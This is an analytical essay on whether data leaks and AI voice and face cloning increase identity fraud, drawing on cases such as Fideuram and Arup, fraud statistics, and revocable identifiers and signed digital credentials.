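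Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, recounts events from a Milan court's seizure order. On 23 February Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. He didn't recognise the number as Messina's, but the message's references and familiar tone reassured him. The message described a secret, urgent purchase of a foreign bank that had to go through Fideuram.

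A man posing as Paolo Nastasi, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, then asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement. He sent a power of attorney that appeared to carry the signatures of Intesa's management and payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Meanwhile, someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive messaged the company's head of finance on WhatsApp, telling him to expect a confidential request from Molesini. Molesini's request then seemed to confirm the message.

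The bank made eleven transfers totalling €95.18 million to accounts in Portugal and Hong Kong. On 25 February the Portuguese bank BPI told Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered the €42.6 million sent to Hong Kong, and €13.1 million remained blocked in Portugal. Those figures leave about €39.5 million missing, but Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports €36 million. Molesini resigned in March and is not under investigation.

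The known use of AI was in the phone call. Molesini knew Nastasi, and il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that he recognised the voice, which later turned out to be a clone. The reports rely on unnamed sources and *Corriere*'s reconstruction of the investigation, and describe no forensic analysis of the call. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the messages or forged the documents, though it could have.

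The same kind of fraud worked before voice cloning was good enough to fool an acquaintance. Il Giornale compares the Fideuram case with an €18 million fraud against the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont. According to reports from 2019, fraudsters held conference calls with managers of the group's Indian subsidiary about a secret acquisition in China, with different people playing the chief executive and a Swiss lawyer. At Fideuram, a cloned voice let one caller pass for a man whose voice the victim knew. It is hard to judge how much the clone mattered, because the forged papers and the message to the head of finance were also persuasive.

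The fraudsters needed to know who could authorise payments, which lawyer Molesini would trust and how to reach two executives by phone, but they did not need to break into any computer system. Roles like these are often public. It is less clear how the fraudsters got the phone numbers, which could have come from a leak, a hacked address book or an ordinary business contact. Neither Reuters nor Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) mentions a leaked register.

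Milan prosecutors are investigating two similar cases, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In May a manager at another bank authorised about €24 million in payments, and a smaller institution lost about €2 million. Both cases involved cloned voices, but investigators have not linked them to each other or to the Fideuram case.

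## How much leaks and AI each add to fraud

As the Fideuram fraud illustrates, a single case rarely reveals how much a leak or an AI tool contributed. The general argument that the two together increase fraud has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaks give criminals identity data that they didn't already have.
2. Organisations accept that data as evidence of who someone is.
3. AI makes it cheaper to turn the data into evidence that passes a check, such as a picture of a card or a moving face.
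4. Therefore leaks and AI together increase fraud.

The premises must hold for the same people and the same checks. Leaks and AI may each cause some fraud without reinforcing each other if, for example, leaked numbers work only at pharmacies and deepfakes work only at banks that no longer rely on those numbers.

### Objections and replies

Another leak of Americans' identity numbers may add little to fraud, because criminals may already have them. The thieves who got into the US tax agency's transcript service in 2015 evidently already had such data, and the much larger Equifax breach followed two years later. Criminals don't need a government register to get faces either. IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026) covers a warning from India's Home Ministry that fraudsters persuade people to blink, turn their heads and speak during deceptive video calls and fake job interviews,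 and record them. Such a recording is probably better raw material for a deepfake than a passport portrait.

The objection is convincing for most American adults but less so for countries whose whole register had not leaked before. A national register also includes people whom earlier leaks missed, such as children, and its entries are usually more accurate than those in a list assembled from old company breaches. A thief with a ten-year-old address may fail a register check that a thief with the Danish file would pass.

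Many organisations no longer accept the data as proof of identity, and most identity theft never depended on it. *Data Breaches* (2019), by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a survey of identity theft in 2016 in which 85 per cent of victims said the latest incident involved only one type of existing account, such as a credit card. Only about 1 per cent of all people aged 16 or over had had a new account opened in their name or their details misused in some other way. Thieves get card numbers from shops and payment companies, so a leaked population register would help with only a small part of this crime.

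But 1 per cent of Americans over 16 is more than two million people, and a criminal needs only one organisation with a weak check. If a phone company issues a replacement SIM card to anyone who knows the customer's identity number, the criminal can receive the codes that a more careful bank sends by text.

Forging the evidence may also never have been the hard part of fraud. A fraudster needs an account to receive the money and someone to withdraw it before the bank notices. A generated face might help open the account, but it doesn't help with the withdrawal. If the supply of people willing to move stolen money limits the number of frauds, cheaper forgeries would mainly increase profits. But cheap tools may bring in people who previously lacked the skill or contacts to commit fraud. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by Socure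 that suggests this, with offenders using genuine identities and targeting more businesses. Socure sells fraud detection, so it benefits if its customers believe this.

Even if all three premises are true, total fraud might stay the same. Criminals might switch to identity fraud from other kinds of fraud, and organisations might tighten their checks once losses rise. But tightening checks takes time, and stricter checks reject more honest applicants, a harm that figures for fraud losses don't include.

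### When leaks and AI multiply

The expected gain from one attempt is *pV* − *c*, as in the earlier example of remote account opening, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the fraud, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. When a bank checks both an applicant's details and their face, *p* is the chance of passing the first check multiplied by the chance of then passing the second.

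Suppose an account is worth €500 to an impostor (all the figures here are invented). Without a leak, the impostor spends €20 finding a victim's details, which pass the bank's register check 20 per cent of the time. With a leaked register, the details cost €1 and pass 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, a forged card and a mask cost €40 and get past the document and face checks 4 per cent of the time. With AI, they cost €4 and pass 20 per cent of the time.

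The table compares the bank with two easier targets. A phone shop gives €300 of goods on credit to anyone whose name, number and address match, without checking a card or face. In the second fraud, a caller pretends to be somebody's child in trouble and asks for €2,000. With an ordinary voice, each call costs €5 in time and works once in a thousand attempts. Using a cloned voice and a language model to do the talking cuts the cost to €1 and raises the success rate to one in a hundred. The register doesn't help the caller because it contains no phone numbers.

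| What the criminal has | Bank: chance of success | Bank: cost | Bank: gain | Phone shop: gain | Call to a parent: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8% | €60 | −€56 | €40 | −€3 |
| Leak only | 3.6% | €41 | −€23 | €269 | −€3 |
| AI only | 4% | €24 | −€4 | €40 | €19 |
| Both | 18% | €5 | €85 | €269 | €19 |

At the bank, the leak multiplies the fraud's chance of success by 4.5 and AI multiplies it by 5, so together they multiply it by 22.5. The fraud is profitable only with both, so the €85 profit can't meaningfully be divided into a share from the leak and a share from AI.

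At the phone shop, the leak makes AI unnecessary. For the call to the parent, AI makes the leak unnecessary.

The effects of the leak and AI at the bank depend on how much an account is worth. A criminal with neither would need an account worth €7,500 to break even. That value falls to about €1,140 with the leak, €600 with AI and €28 with both. An account worth €2,000 would therefore attract criminals who had either one, and having both would matter most for small frauds that were not previously worth the effort.

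If the first premise is false and criminals could already buy accurate records for €1, they were in the table's "leak only" row before the latest leak. AI would then account for the whole change from a loss of €23 to a gain of €85, and the new leak would add nothing.

### Fraud after large breaches

GAO's *Personal Information* (2007) examined the 24 largest breaches that news media reported between January 2000 and June 2005. Three apparently led to fraud on existing accounts, and one led to new accounts in victims' names. The report found no clear evidence of identity theft after 18 others and was inconclusive on the remaining two.

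The 18 make breaches look safer than they are, because the 24 cases were so varied. In nine of them, someone lost backup tapes or stole computer equipment, which a thief may want only to resell, and the auditors linked none of these to fraud. In another 13, someone hacked into a system or obtained data by deception. This group, which includes all four breaches with known fraud, is a better comparison for a register that someone has deliberately copied.

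The breach that led to new accounts resembled the Danish leak. Criminals posed as legitimate customers of ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, and got the details of about 162,000 people. GAO also describes a smaller case at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator. A former intern improperly accessed staff records, and someone used them to borrow more than $425,000 in employees' names.

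The auditors could count only fraud that somebody had traced to a breach, which they say is difficult. In about 65 per cent of identity theft complaints over an eleven-month period, the victim didn't know or didn't report how the thief had got the information. People who had received a breach notice tended to blame that breach for any mistake on their credit report. Thieves sometimes waited a year or more before using the data. GAO cites a private study which estimated that at most 0.1 per cent of people in four breaches suffered new-account fraud, although two of the breaches had not exposed the kind of data that such fraud requires. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 8,800 victims in a leak the size of Denmark's.

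Researchers have also looked for the effect of leaks in state-level statistics. American states began at different times to require companies to notify victims of a breach. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009 and estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. If warning people reduces identity theft, leaks must cause some of it. However, the effect is small, and the laws may also have worked by making companies more careful. A 2020 study by Bisogni and Asghari, covering 2005 to 2017, found that states with more breaches had more identity theft, but mainly because they had more people. It also found that notification laws slightly reduced identity theft.

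The clearest sign that criminals hold large stocks of usable identity data comes from the pandemic. In 2020, American states were paying emergency unemployment benefits quickly and with few checks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received about 406,000 reports that year of someone misusing a person's details to obtain government documents or benefits, up from about 23,000 in 2019. Reports had fallen to 65,720 by 2025, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Leaked data kept growing throughout this period, so it can't explain the fall. More likely, reports fell because the emergency payments ended and states checked claimants more carefully. Few criminals could have used generative AI in 2020, so the surge evidently didn't depend on it.

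### The Langley loans

In June 2018, American prosecutors seemed to have found criminals using the background-check records stolen from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The Justice Department's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018) announced that a Maryland woman had admitted taking part in a scheme that used the identities of victims of the OPM breach. In 2015 and 2016, Langley Federal Credit Union in Virginia received many online applications in stolen names. It paid out personal and vehicle loans before discovering the fraud, and some of the cheques went to people posing as car sellers.

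Three days later, the department added that many victims of the credit union fraud had said they were victims of the OPM breach, but that it was still investigating where the fraudsters had got the data. Nextgov's *DOJ Admits Error Linking ID Theft Case to OPM Breach* (2018) describes a later letter to Senator Mark Warner, in which a senior official, Stephen Boyd, conceded that the announcement had implied a "premature conclusion". The victims also had employment and location in common, so their data could have come from another source.

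The prosecutors' mistake is easy to make because the breach covered 21.5 million people, roughly one American adult in twelve, and probably a much higher proportion of the members of a credit union that serves many public employees. A thief who had stolen a local employer's payroll records would also have had many OPM victims on the list. In Denmark, the overlap would be even weaker evidence that the leak led to the fraud. The leak covered nearly everyone, so almost any Dane who suffers identity fraud will also be a victim of the leak, whether or not the fraudster ever saw the file.

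Insurance payouts to victims of the OPM breach give a rough idea of how much harm they suffered. OPM committed about $421 million to credit monitoring, insurance and other services for them, according to GAO. By September 2018 about three million people had used the services, and the insurance had paid about 61 of them an average of $1,800, or some $110,000 in total. Payouts don't include losses that banks refunded or losses of people who never signed up. Still, 61 payouts would be surprisingly few if criminals were using the stolen files on a large scale, and they are consistent with the official view that Chinese spies took the files.

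### What official statistics count as AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives figures for complaints related to AI, which the centre did not record separately in the previous two years. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 were related to AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4 per cent.

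| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Identity theft | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% |

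Business email compromise includes frauds like Fideuram's, in which someone tricks a company into making a payment.

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. This includes too many complaints, since somebody who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the fraudsters never used it. It also misses people who didn't realise that a voice or letter was AI-generated. The undercount is probably worst for identity theft, because somebody whose name is on a fraudulent loan never saw the ID card or face that the lender accepted, and may know only that a debt collector has called, whereas a victim of investment fraud at least saw the messages or video.

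The report compares the $632 million with the total for investment fraud and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The comparison can't support this, because fraudsters may not have used AI in most of those cases.

The FTC's figures cover more kinds of fraud. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, with about half of the losses from investment scams. Imposter scams, the most common type, accounted for over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. The FTC says some of the costliest impersonations begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. Accurate personal details could make such an alert more convincing, and AI could write it, but the loss figures don't measure how often either happened. The FBI's centre sends its complaints to the FTC, so adding the two agencies' totals would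 count some losses twice.

The timing of the increase isn't clear evidence that AI caused it. Reported losses rose from about $3 billion in 2020 to more than $6 billion in 2021, nearly $9 billion in 2022 and more than $10 billion in 2023. They roughly tripled in the two years before generative AI tools were widely available, and have grown by about a quarter a year since 2023. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but a simple before-and-after comparison doesn't show that it sped up the growth.

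Nobody knows how much fraud goes unreported. One study found that only about 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a business-run complaints service. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that American consumers may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Reported losses were just over $12 billion. A change in the share of victims who complain could therefore look like a large change in fraud. Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress in *Consumer Protection* that federal agencies had neither a shared definition of a scam nor a single estimate of the total.

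European evidence doesn't show how much leaks and AI each add to fraud either. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that AI was making online fraud faster and more convincing, but it based this judgement on police intelligence rather than a count of cases. According to the trade body UK Finance, British banks reported losing about £1.17 billion to fraud in 2024, roughly the same as in 2023, even though voice cloning and image generation improved over that period.

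In Australia, the phone company Optus lost the records of about ten million people in September 2022, yet reported scam losses fell by 13.1 per cent from 2022 to 2023. The government credits a new national anti-scam centre, according to Bagdoyan. The fall shows that a large leak and better AI need not raise total reported losses if the authorities and the banks respond. The leak may still have done harm, because scam losses leave out much identity theft and might have fallen further without the leak.

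### Growth rates from identity-checking companies

Companies that sell identity checks publish much more dramatic numbers. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that deepfake detections at one of them, Entrust, rose by 165 per cent in a year. Entrust (2026) also announced that sophisticated document fraud had increased twentyfold.

These figures count attempts that Entrust caught, so a rise may mean more attacks or better detection. Suppose the software faces 1,000 deepfake attempts in one year and catches 40 per cent, or 400. The next year there are 1,325 attempts, but a better version catches 80 per cent, or 1,060. Detections rise by 165 per cent, while the number of deepfakes that get through falls from 600 to 265. If the software became worse at catching deepfakes, Entrust could report fewer detections while its customers lost more money.

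A growth rate also doesn't show the starting number. An increase of 165 per cent could be from 100 cases to 265, or from 100,000 to 265,000. One fraudster with an automated program can make hundreds of attempts, and the total grows when the company signs up new customers. Some deepfakes will have replaced the printed photos and masks that the same fraudsters would otherwise have used. Even if every attempt were a separate crime, the count wouldn't show what an account was worth to the criminal or whether the bank later stopped the payment.

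Entrust's figures for the share of fraud attempts that involve deepfakes are a little more informative than growth rates. Infosecurity Magazine's *One Deepfake Digital Identity Attack Strikes Every Five Minutes* reports that deepfakes made up 24 per cent of fraudulent attempts at face checks that require movement. A year later, Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) linked them to one in five attempts at biometric fraud of any kind. The two percentages refer to different groups of attempts, so they can't show whether deepfakes became more or less common. They are still decent evidence that criminals regularly try deepfakes on banks and other businesses, since a company probably wouldn't detect so many if almost nobody used them.

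### A video call in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and described a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues removed the doubt. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

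Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had probably made the fakes from public online video and audio of the staff. The figures on the call gave orders but did not really converse. The fraud did not require a government record, because no one asked the people on the call for an identity number or a document. The fraudsters needed to know who worked at the company and how to reach an employee who could make payments.

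AI mattered in this fraud because it let strangers appear on video as several of the employee's colleagues at once, which no impersonator could have done convincingly before. In the model, this raised *p*. The reduction in *c* hardly mattered, because with $25 million at stake, an attempt with a one in a thousand chance of success is worth $25,000 on average, enough to pay for a good deal of skilled work by hand. This is the reverse of the argument's third premise, which fits mass fraud against banks much better than a single large theft.

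### Which kinds of fraud the evidence covers

There is good evidence that stolen identity records lead to fraud against organisations that accept them as proof of identity. Examples include the cases involving tax transcripts, the bank regulator's staff and pandemic benefits, none of which required generative AI. Officials could at least estimate the losses in the first two.

Cloned voices and faces have helped criminals steal large sums from companies, as at Arup and Fideuram. But these few high-profile cases can't show how common the crime is, because companies that stopped such a call or lost a smaller sum have little reason to publicise it.

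Investment fraud accounts for most of the losses in complaints that mention AI. Its victims send their own money, usually after a long conversation, so the fraudster doesn't have to pass an identity check and has little use for a leaked identity number. AI could well make these conversations cheaper to run and more persuasive, but the official figures can't show how much of the losses are due to AI.

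We have the least evidence about fraud that combines leaked records with generated faces to open accounts on a large scale. Laboratory tests show that this method would get past some identity checks. The US Treasury's 2024 warning about generated identity documents and stolen personal details drew on banks' reports of suspected cases but did not estimate the losses. This lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think such fraud is rare. A bank that accepts a deepfake doesn't know it has, and when it finds an unpaid loan, it usually can't tell where the borrower got the victim's details.

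The Danish hacker's file omits everyone born in 1977, so it could be used to measure the effect of a leak. If criminals start using the file, identity fraud should rise among Danes born in 1976 and 1978 but not among those born in 1977. Danish CPR numbers start with the holder's birth date, so the police or the banks could compare these groups without tracing individual cases. The comparison would fail if someone else had taken a complete copy of the register. If the hacker keeps his word and never sells the file, fraud rates should be about the same in all three groups.

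## Numbers, credentials and biometrics that can be replaced

The people in the Danish hacker's file still have the CPR numbers he copied. But if a bank leaked millions of passwords, it would make its customers choose new ones. Making a leaked item useless in this way is called revocation. Everyone who accepted the old item has to stop accepting it, and the person has to get a new one that the leak doesn't reveal.

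Payment cards come close to this ideal. When Marta Novak reports that someone has stolen her card number, her bank blocks it. Nearly every payment needs the bank's approval, so the old number fails even in shops where the staff don't know about the theft. The bank then sends her a card with a new number, which the thief can't work out from the old one. The bank has to do both, because the new card lets Marta pay by card again but doesn't stop the thief from using the old number.

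### Replacing an identity number

South Korea gives each resident a 13-digit number that starts with their birth date and a digit for their sex. For decades the law let people correct a mistaken number but not replace a leaked one. *Resident registration number change should be allowed* (Lee, 2015) reported that the Constitutional Court had ruled this unconstitutional and ordered the National Assembly to change the law by the end of 2017.

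Since May 2017, a committee at the interior ministry has ruled on applications from people whom a leaked number has harmed or could harm. Successful applicants get a new number with a different last six digits. Jo's *Three Years Since Resident Registration Number Change Implemented* reports 2,405 applications and about 1,500 approvals in the first three years. The largest group of successful applicants, 550 people, were victims of voice phishing (fraudulent phone calls). Another 327 had suffered identity theft and 319 domestic violence. According to Asia Economy's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Begins Full Implementation*, the committee has 90 days to decide, or 45 if someone's life or safety is in danger, and it can extend the deadline in an urgent case by up to 30 days.

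The committee replaces only a tiny share of the numbers that leak. It approved 1,225 changes in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Name, resident number changes to automatically apply at all financial institutions* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Over 5 mil. resident registration number records leaked in Korea*, reports 5.05 million leaked records containing resident numbers in cases where regulators acted between 2021 and September 2026, or roughly 880,000 a year. The same person can appear several times in that total, and some of the records were encrypted, but hundreds of records still leaked for each number changed. Few people seem to request a change. Asia Economy's *Identity Theft Leads to Changing Even ○○○○○○* reports 9,318 requests in the seven years to August 2024.

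Even after someone gets a new number, the old one still works in some places. People with a new number have to visit every financial institution where they have an account, according to The Korea Times. Until they do, the bank still has the old number on file, and a thief who gives that number will match the bank's record. In August 2026, a government committee said it would try to get institutions to share number changes with each other.

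The new number is also partly predictable. Its first seven digits stay the same, so anyone who has the old number needs only the last six. Some of those digits used to represent the place of registration, but South Korea has assigned them at random since October 2020. That leaves up to a million possibilities, which is enough to protect the number unless a service allows repeated guesses.

Changing the number also disrupts any identifiers that organisations have calculated from it. Korean online services recognise people by "connecting information", which the law firm Shin & Kim's *Key Considerations Regarding the Accelerated Implementation of Measures for the Separate Storage* describes as an irreversibly encrypted resident number. A thief can't recover the number from it, but different services hold the same value for the same person, so the thief can use it to match people across two stolen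 customer files. Lee (2026) counts more than 2.78 million leaked records of connecting information or of a related value that websites use to detect people who register twice. If Marta were Korean and got a new resident number, her connecting information would change too, and a shop would treat her as a new customer unless someone told it that both values were hers.

American rules are stricter. The Social Security Administration may assign a new number if someone is still misusing a victim's number after the victim has tried everything else. SSA's *Identity Theft and Your Social Security Number* explains that people whose cards are lost or stolen don't qualify without evidence of misuse, and that nobody can get a new number to avoid the consequences of bankruptcy. It warns that a new number "won't guarantee you a fresh start". The tax authority, motor vehicle departments, banks and credit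 bureaus keep records under the old number, and a bureau may find those records through the victim's name and address. If it doesn't, the victim has no credit history and may struggle to borrow.

AARP's *Is it possible to get a new Social Security number?* explains that the Social Security Administration cross-references a person's old and new numbers to preserve their earnings history, since their pension depends on decades of earnings recorded under the old number. Hospitals and courts need similar links, and so do creditors, because otherwise anyone could escape a debt by reporting a leak. Denmark would need the same kind of link if it issued new CPR numbers, which B.T. reported that the Danish minister had not ruled out.

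A number that people use as a name is hard to revoke, because a name is useful for staying the same and being known to many organisations. If the number is replaced, those organisations have to link the old number to the new one, and the link can leak from each place that stores it.

India has tried to get round this by letting people use a temporary number, called a virtual ID, in place of the permanent one. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) announced it in January 2018, about a week after the *Tribune* had bought access to the Aadhaar portal. The Week's *This is how UIDAI's 'Virtual ID' for Aadhaar will work* describes a random 16-digit number that people can give to a bank or phone company checking their identity. UIDAI can match it to the holder's Aadhaar number, but nobody can calculate one from the other. According to UIDAI's *How does an Aadhaar number holder obtain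 VID?*, only the holder can create a virtual ID, and each person has one valid at a time.

A virtual ID meets both parts of the definition because UIDAI answers every query about it, so a replaced one stops working everywhere at once, and the new one is random. But the Aadhaar number behind it doesn't change, so a virtual ID doesn't protect someone whose Aadhaar number has already leaked if a hotel or shop still accepts the printed card. The holder can also replace the virtual ID by text message from the registered phone number, so a criminal who gets that number moved to another SIM card may be able to do the same.

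### Signed credentials

A digital credential can leave Marta's identity number alone and replace only the proof. Suppose the state issues one for her phone. The phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected hardware. The issuer checks who Marta is, writes a statement *m* that contains her name, her birth date and the phone's public key, and signs it with its own private key. When Marta applies for a bank account, the bank sends a new random number *r*, and her phone signs it. The bank's rule is:

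accept if and only if the issuer's public key verifies the signature on *m*, and the public key inside *m* verifies the signature on *r*

A screenshot of the credential fails because it contains no signatures. If a thief stole the whole signed statement from a shop that had stored it, the issuer's signature would be genuine, but the thief couldn't sign the bank's random number without Marta's phone. An image generator can draw a convincing credential but can't produce the issuer's signature, and more realistic images don't help because the bank's software doesn't check images. This is the main difference from the document and face checks described earlier, which estimate how likely something is to be genuine and become less reliable as forgeries improve.

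Even with the keys, a thief can pass as Marta by getting her phone and unlocking it, or by persuading the issuer to put her name on a credential for a different phone. Leaked data can help with the second method.

A credential can also reduce the personal data that other organisations hold and could leak. The issuer signs a list of scrambled values, one for each fact, and Marta's phone supplies the readable version of only the facts she agrees to share. At a marijuana dispensary, she could prove she was over 21 without revealing her name or address. If the shops that used IDScan.net had accepted proofs like this instead of scanning licences, there would have been no scans of their customers' licences to steal.

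### What a passport chip proves

Many countries have put chips in passports since the mid-2000s. The chip holds a portrait and the text of the passport's machine-readable lines. EU passports also store fingerprints, which only authorised readers can access. An inspector or a bank's app can run several checks on the chip, but some don't detect a copied chip.

| Check | How it works | What it establishes | Does a cloned chip pass? |
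|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | The reader derives a password from text printed in the passport | The reader has had sight of the passport or its details | Yes |
| Passive authentication | The reader checks the issuer's signature on the stored data | The issuer signed this text and portrait, and nobody has altered them | Yes |
| Active authentication | The chip signs a random number with a private key that never leaves it | The chip is the original | No |
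| Chip authentication | The chip uses such a private key to set up an encrypted connection with the reader | The chip is the original | No |

International rules require passports to support passive authentication but leave the two checks against cloning optional. EU passports support chip authentication.

A bank that runs only passive authentication can confirm that the portrait is Marta's official one, but not that the applicant has her passport. Someone who once read the chip, such as a hotel clerk, could have kept all the data the check uses. The face check still matters because the thief can't swap the portrait without breaking the signature.

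The bank should choose the random number itself. If an app on the applicant's phone runs the check and reports the result, an impostor who controls the phone may be able to change the reported result.

### Withdrawing a credential

The issuer's signature stays mathematically valid after Marta loses her phone, so the bank needs another way to check whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential.

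Many systems use a status list, which is a long string of bits that the issuer publishes. Each credential contains its position in the string, and the bit at that position might be 0 if the credential is valid and 1 if it has been withdrawn. The bank downloads the whole string and looks up one position, so the issuer doesn't learn whose credential the bank is checking. A list of a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes before compression. Banks usually keep a copy to avoid downloading the list for every customer, so a withdrawn credential keeps working until the copy expires.

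An issuer can instead give out credentials that expire quickly and let the phone fetch new ones. If each lasts seven days and the issuer stops renewing Marta's as soon as she reports the loss, a thief who can unlock her phone can keep using her credential for three and a half days on average. The EU's technical framework for its identity wallet doesn't require any other way to withdraw credentials that last 24 hours or less. But short lifetimes put more load on the issuer's servers, and if those fail for two days, everybody's 24-hour credentials stop working.

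Either method meets the definition of revocation, because Marta's new phone creates its own random keys and nothing in the old credential reveals them. But a shop that verifies the signature without checking the status list will accept a stolen credential until it expires.

Passports are harder to withdraw because they commonly last ten years and no one can switch off the chip remotely. Border police can look up a stolen passport in Interpol's database, but banks generally can't.

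### Estonia in 2017

Estonia has had to withdraw credentials from more than half its population. Its identity cards carry cryptographic keys that people use to log in to banks and public services and to sign documents. On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers told Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon. Someone who knew a card's public key could in theory calculate its private key, and then log in or sign as the holder. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards and other identity documents issued since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people.

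The calculation was expensive. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had suggested graphics cards might cut the average cost to $2,000 of electricity per key. At that price, breaking all the affected keys would cost about $1.5 billion, but breaking one that belonged to a rich person or a company director could be profitable, and the cost was likely to fall.

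RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that the authorities released a software update on 25 October and, at midnight on 3 November, suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards. These certificates are signed statements that tie each key to a person. Suspension, unlike revocation, can be reversed. In *Important information for ID-card users* (2017), the Estonian bank LHV told customers that they could not log in with a suspended card until they had renewed its certificates, either on a computer with a card reader or at a police service centre.

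Technical faults made the first days difficult. The police extended their opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres. By 8 December about 330,000 cards had new certificates, and the authorities gave the remaining cardholders until 31 March 2018 to renew theirs before permanent revocation. Some people avoided the problem by switching to Mobile-ID, which keeps the keys on a phone's SIM card. Mobile-ID gained 26,000 users.

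Estonia's old certificates stopped working across the country's online services, and the new keys were unrelated to the old ones. Nobody's personal code changed, because Estonia treats the codes as public identifiers. In about a month, Estonia replaced more than 200 times as many credentials as South Korea replaced numbers in three years. The comparison is a little unfair, because Estonia made everyone renew and South Korea acts only on individual requests, but Korean banks would have struggled to absorb 330,000 new numbers in a month.

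RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) attributes much of Estonia's success to preparation. Estonia could update cards remotely and suspend certificates, while other countries with the same chips had to revoke them. The cards also contained more than one cryptographic method, so the update could switch to a secure one without replacing the cards. RIA thought the damage would have been much worse without the alternatives.

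The case also shows how one supplier's mistake can expose a whole country at once. The flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, and it was the researchers who warned Estonia, because the supplier's notifications had failed. The vulnerable keys kept working for about nine weeks after that warning. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued that Estonia had shown the other member states how serious the security problems of such government projects could be. That seems right as a warning against depending on a single chip, but a country that identified people by numbers they recite would have had no credential it could suspend.

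### The EU wallet and American mobile licences

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds signed versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and educational records. Hardly any country will meet the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), Gatis Ozols, a senior official at Latvia's digital ministry, said on 2 December that it was already clear practically no country would be ready. Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* had promised a first version for December.

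Part of the delay comes from the European Commission, which is still working on the rules for certifying wallets. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as finding that no wallet was in use or certified in early 2026, and that nobody expected a technical standard for wallet security by the end of the year. An official assessment published by the Council of the EU nevertheless gave the wallet its top grade, "significant progress", partly because every member state was developing one. None of the other 41 recommendations received that grade. Wallets still in development are of little use yet to banks that want to accept them.

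Governments also disagree about what the wallet should contain. The required data are a person's names, birth date, birthplace and nationality. Euractiv's *Capitals at odds with Brussels* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to add a portrait, that Spain, the Netherlands, Italy, Estonia and several other countries opposed it, and that the Commission gave up on putting the draft to a vote. A signed portrait would let a bank check that the person holding the phone was the person named in the credential. Every service that asked for the portrait would also receive a high-quality official picture, and some would eventually leak it.

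The United States has no national equivalent. About twenty states had issued mobile driving licences by the end of 2025, and federal airport security accepted them at more than 250 airports, but most American drivers probably still have only the plastic card. Mobile licences follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, in which the state signs the licence and the phone proves that it holds the matching key. That standard covers showing a licence in person, while opening an account from home needs a newer companion specification that fewer businesses support. A bank also needs every state's public key, which the association of motor vehicle departments collects and distributes.

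### Tracking and central control

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the EU wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track. A simple credential would allow such tracking. If Marta's phone shows the same public key and issuer signature to her pharmacy, her bank and a dating site, they can match their records of her, just as Korean services can with connecting information. Revealing only her age wouldn't prevent this, because the key would still identify her.

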